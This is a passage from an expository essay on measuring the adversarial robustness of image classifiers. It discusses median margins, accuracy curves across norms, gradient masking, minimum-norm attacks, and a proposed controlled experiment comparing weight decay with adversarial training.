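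The median margin, which Schott and colleagues used on MNIST, is the perturbation size at which accuracy falls to 50%. A constant classifier has a median of zero, so it cannot rank first. Very large margins on a few images also have no effect on the median. Suppose model A has a margin of 4/255 on each of five images, while model B has margins of 1/255 on three of them and 9/255 and 12/255 on the other two. B has the higher average, 4.8/255 to 4/255, but A has the higher median, 4/255 to 1/255. A is clearly better for someone who wants most images to withstand moderate changes. However, the median does not show how accuracy declines before and after it reaches 50%.

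Using whole curves avoids having to choose one number. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer proposed them, and Risse and colleagues recommend them as the standard tool. The curves can also show when training has fitted a particular bound. For one defence on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, the curve's slope changed at about the ε used in training. Risse and colleagues suggest that training may have moved the decision boundary only just beyond the required distance.

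One still needs accuracy curves in several norms. For a linear classifier, the curve in one norm is a stretched copy of the curve in another. With weights (2, 1), for example, accuracy at an L∞ size of 0.5 equals accuracy at an L1 size of 0.75. But the stretch factor differs between classifiers, so two classifiers' curves can cross in L2 but not in L∞.

None of these measures covers inputs that belong to no class, such as pure noise. A calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. No label is right for noise, so the classifier should ideally give every class the same probability. Galloway and colleagues took a single gradient step from random noise towards each class and recorded how often that class became the top prediction. For the small network with weight decay, this rate was close to its maximum at 16/255, but the chosen class never reached 50%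 probability there, which is sensible. However, a classifier that gave every class 10% on every input would do even better on noise, so confidence on noise can only supplement a measure of accuracy.

### How to know that the attack was strong enough

All these measures depend on finding the harmful perturbations. The defences that failed in 2018 hid them by using rounding or randomness to block gradients, but ordinary training can have a similar effect, known as gradient masking. If the correct class's score is 110 higher than the others, the other classes have a probability of about e⁻¹¹⁰, which is smaller than the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic. The computed gradient of the cross-entropy can then be exactly zero.

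Multiplying a network's scores by a large constant can therefore make PGD miss adversarial examples without moving the network's boundary. Weight decay tends to shrink the scores, which prevents this failure. An attack that ignores the scale of the scores may make a network trained without decay look more robust than it is, which would bias the comparison against decay. Attacks that use a ratio of score differences instead of the cross-entropy avoid the problem, because rescaling the scores does not affect the ratio.

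Galloway and colleagues credit Athalye, Carlini and Wagner with the simple check of enlarging the perturbation until accuracy reaches zero. A large enough perturbation must defeat any classifier that uses more than one label, because the attacker can substitute an image that the classifier labels differently. If accuracy levels off above zero, the attack has stopped working. In their own L∞ test on CIFAR-10, Galloway and colleagues stopped at 128/255, when accuracy had fallen to chance. Reaching chance is a much weaker check, because a perturbation of that size can turn every image grey, which also reduces accuracy to chance and requires no gradients. Even an attack that reaches zero may have missed smaller perturbations that would have caused errors.

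Minimum-norm attacks suit whole curves better than PGD because they find one distance for each image, which is enough to draw the entire curve, while PGD has to run again at every ε. But finding the smallest perturbation is harder, as *AttackBench* (2024) explains, because "misclassified" is a yes-or-no condition with no gradient to follow. Scionis and colleagues adapted a form of PGD to this search by shrinking the permitted perturbation size after each success and enlarging it after each failure.

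They combined several minimum-norm attacks and kept the smallest perturbation any of them found for each image. They greedily divided up to 12,000 forward and backward passes per image among the attacks, repeatedly adding passes where these improved the estimate most. On 13 models not used in this design, the combined attack came at least as close as AutoAttack to the strongest known curve on all 13 in L1, 12 in L2 and 10 in L∞. The test may slightly disadvantage AutoAttack, because they had to interpolate its curve from ten perturbation sizes. AutoAttack fell furthest behind in L2 on an ImageNet model that apparently comes from Rodríguez-Muñoz and Wang's work on input gradients, which is a reason to attack models trained with gradient penalties especially carefully.

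Scionis and colleagues also rank defences without choosing an ε. They divide the area under each model's curve by the area for an imaginary model that matches, on each image, the most robust real model in the pool. The score therefore depends on which models are in the pool, and it shares the weaknesses of any area-based score. Adding ten constant classifiers, one for each CIFAR-10 class, would make the imaginary model robust to any perturbation. The actual pool contains 30 working models, all trained on attacked inputs, so the benchmark has no result for weight decay or gradient descent alone. Among these models, Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair whose L∞ curves crossed beyond the usual ε.

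### A fair test

The comparison between the small network and the WideResNet changed both the architecture and the training method. A fair test would use one architecture and combine three levels of weight decay (none, the usual amount and a much stronger one) with four forms of adversarial training (none, L∞, L2 and several norms together), giving twelve conditions. The condition with neither method, trained by SGD, would test gradient descent alone. Five runs of each condition would require training 60 networks, which is feasible for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10.

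Repeating the test without batch normalisation would be worthwhile, because weight decay acts on normalised layers largely by changing the effective learning rate. For the same reason, each condition needs its own learning rate. The rule for choosing it should be fixed beforehand and be the same for all conditions, since tuning for clean accuracy can favour a different method from tuning for robustness.

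Each network should then be tested with minimum-norm attacks in L0, L1, L2 and L∞, including some that do not use gradients, and the experimenters should confirm that accuracy reaches zero. Random noise, swapped pixels and the multi-norm test suites would add perturbations that none of the networks had been trained on. People should label a sample of the perturbed images at several perturbation sizes. The main curves would end at the size where those labels begin to change. Beyond that size, predictions would be scored against the new labels, so that a network is also marked wrong if it keeps its original answer when the correct label has changed. Every graph should include clean accuracy and the accuracy of a constant classifier.

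Galloway and colleagues' position would be strongly supported if weight decay alone matched adversarial training within that range, particularly in norms not used in the adversarial training. If weight decay helped only when combined with adversarial training, it would be a useful supplement but not a substitute. Gradient descent alone would be sufficient only if the SGD network with neither method came close to the best of the other eleven networks.
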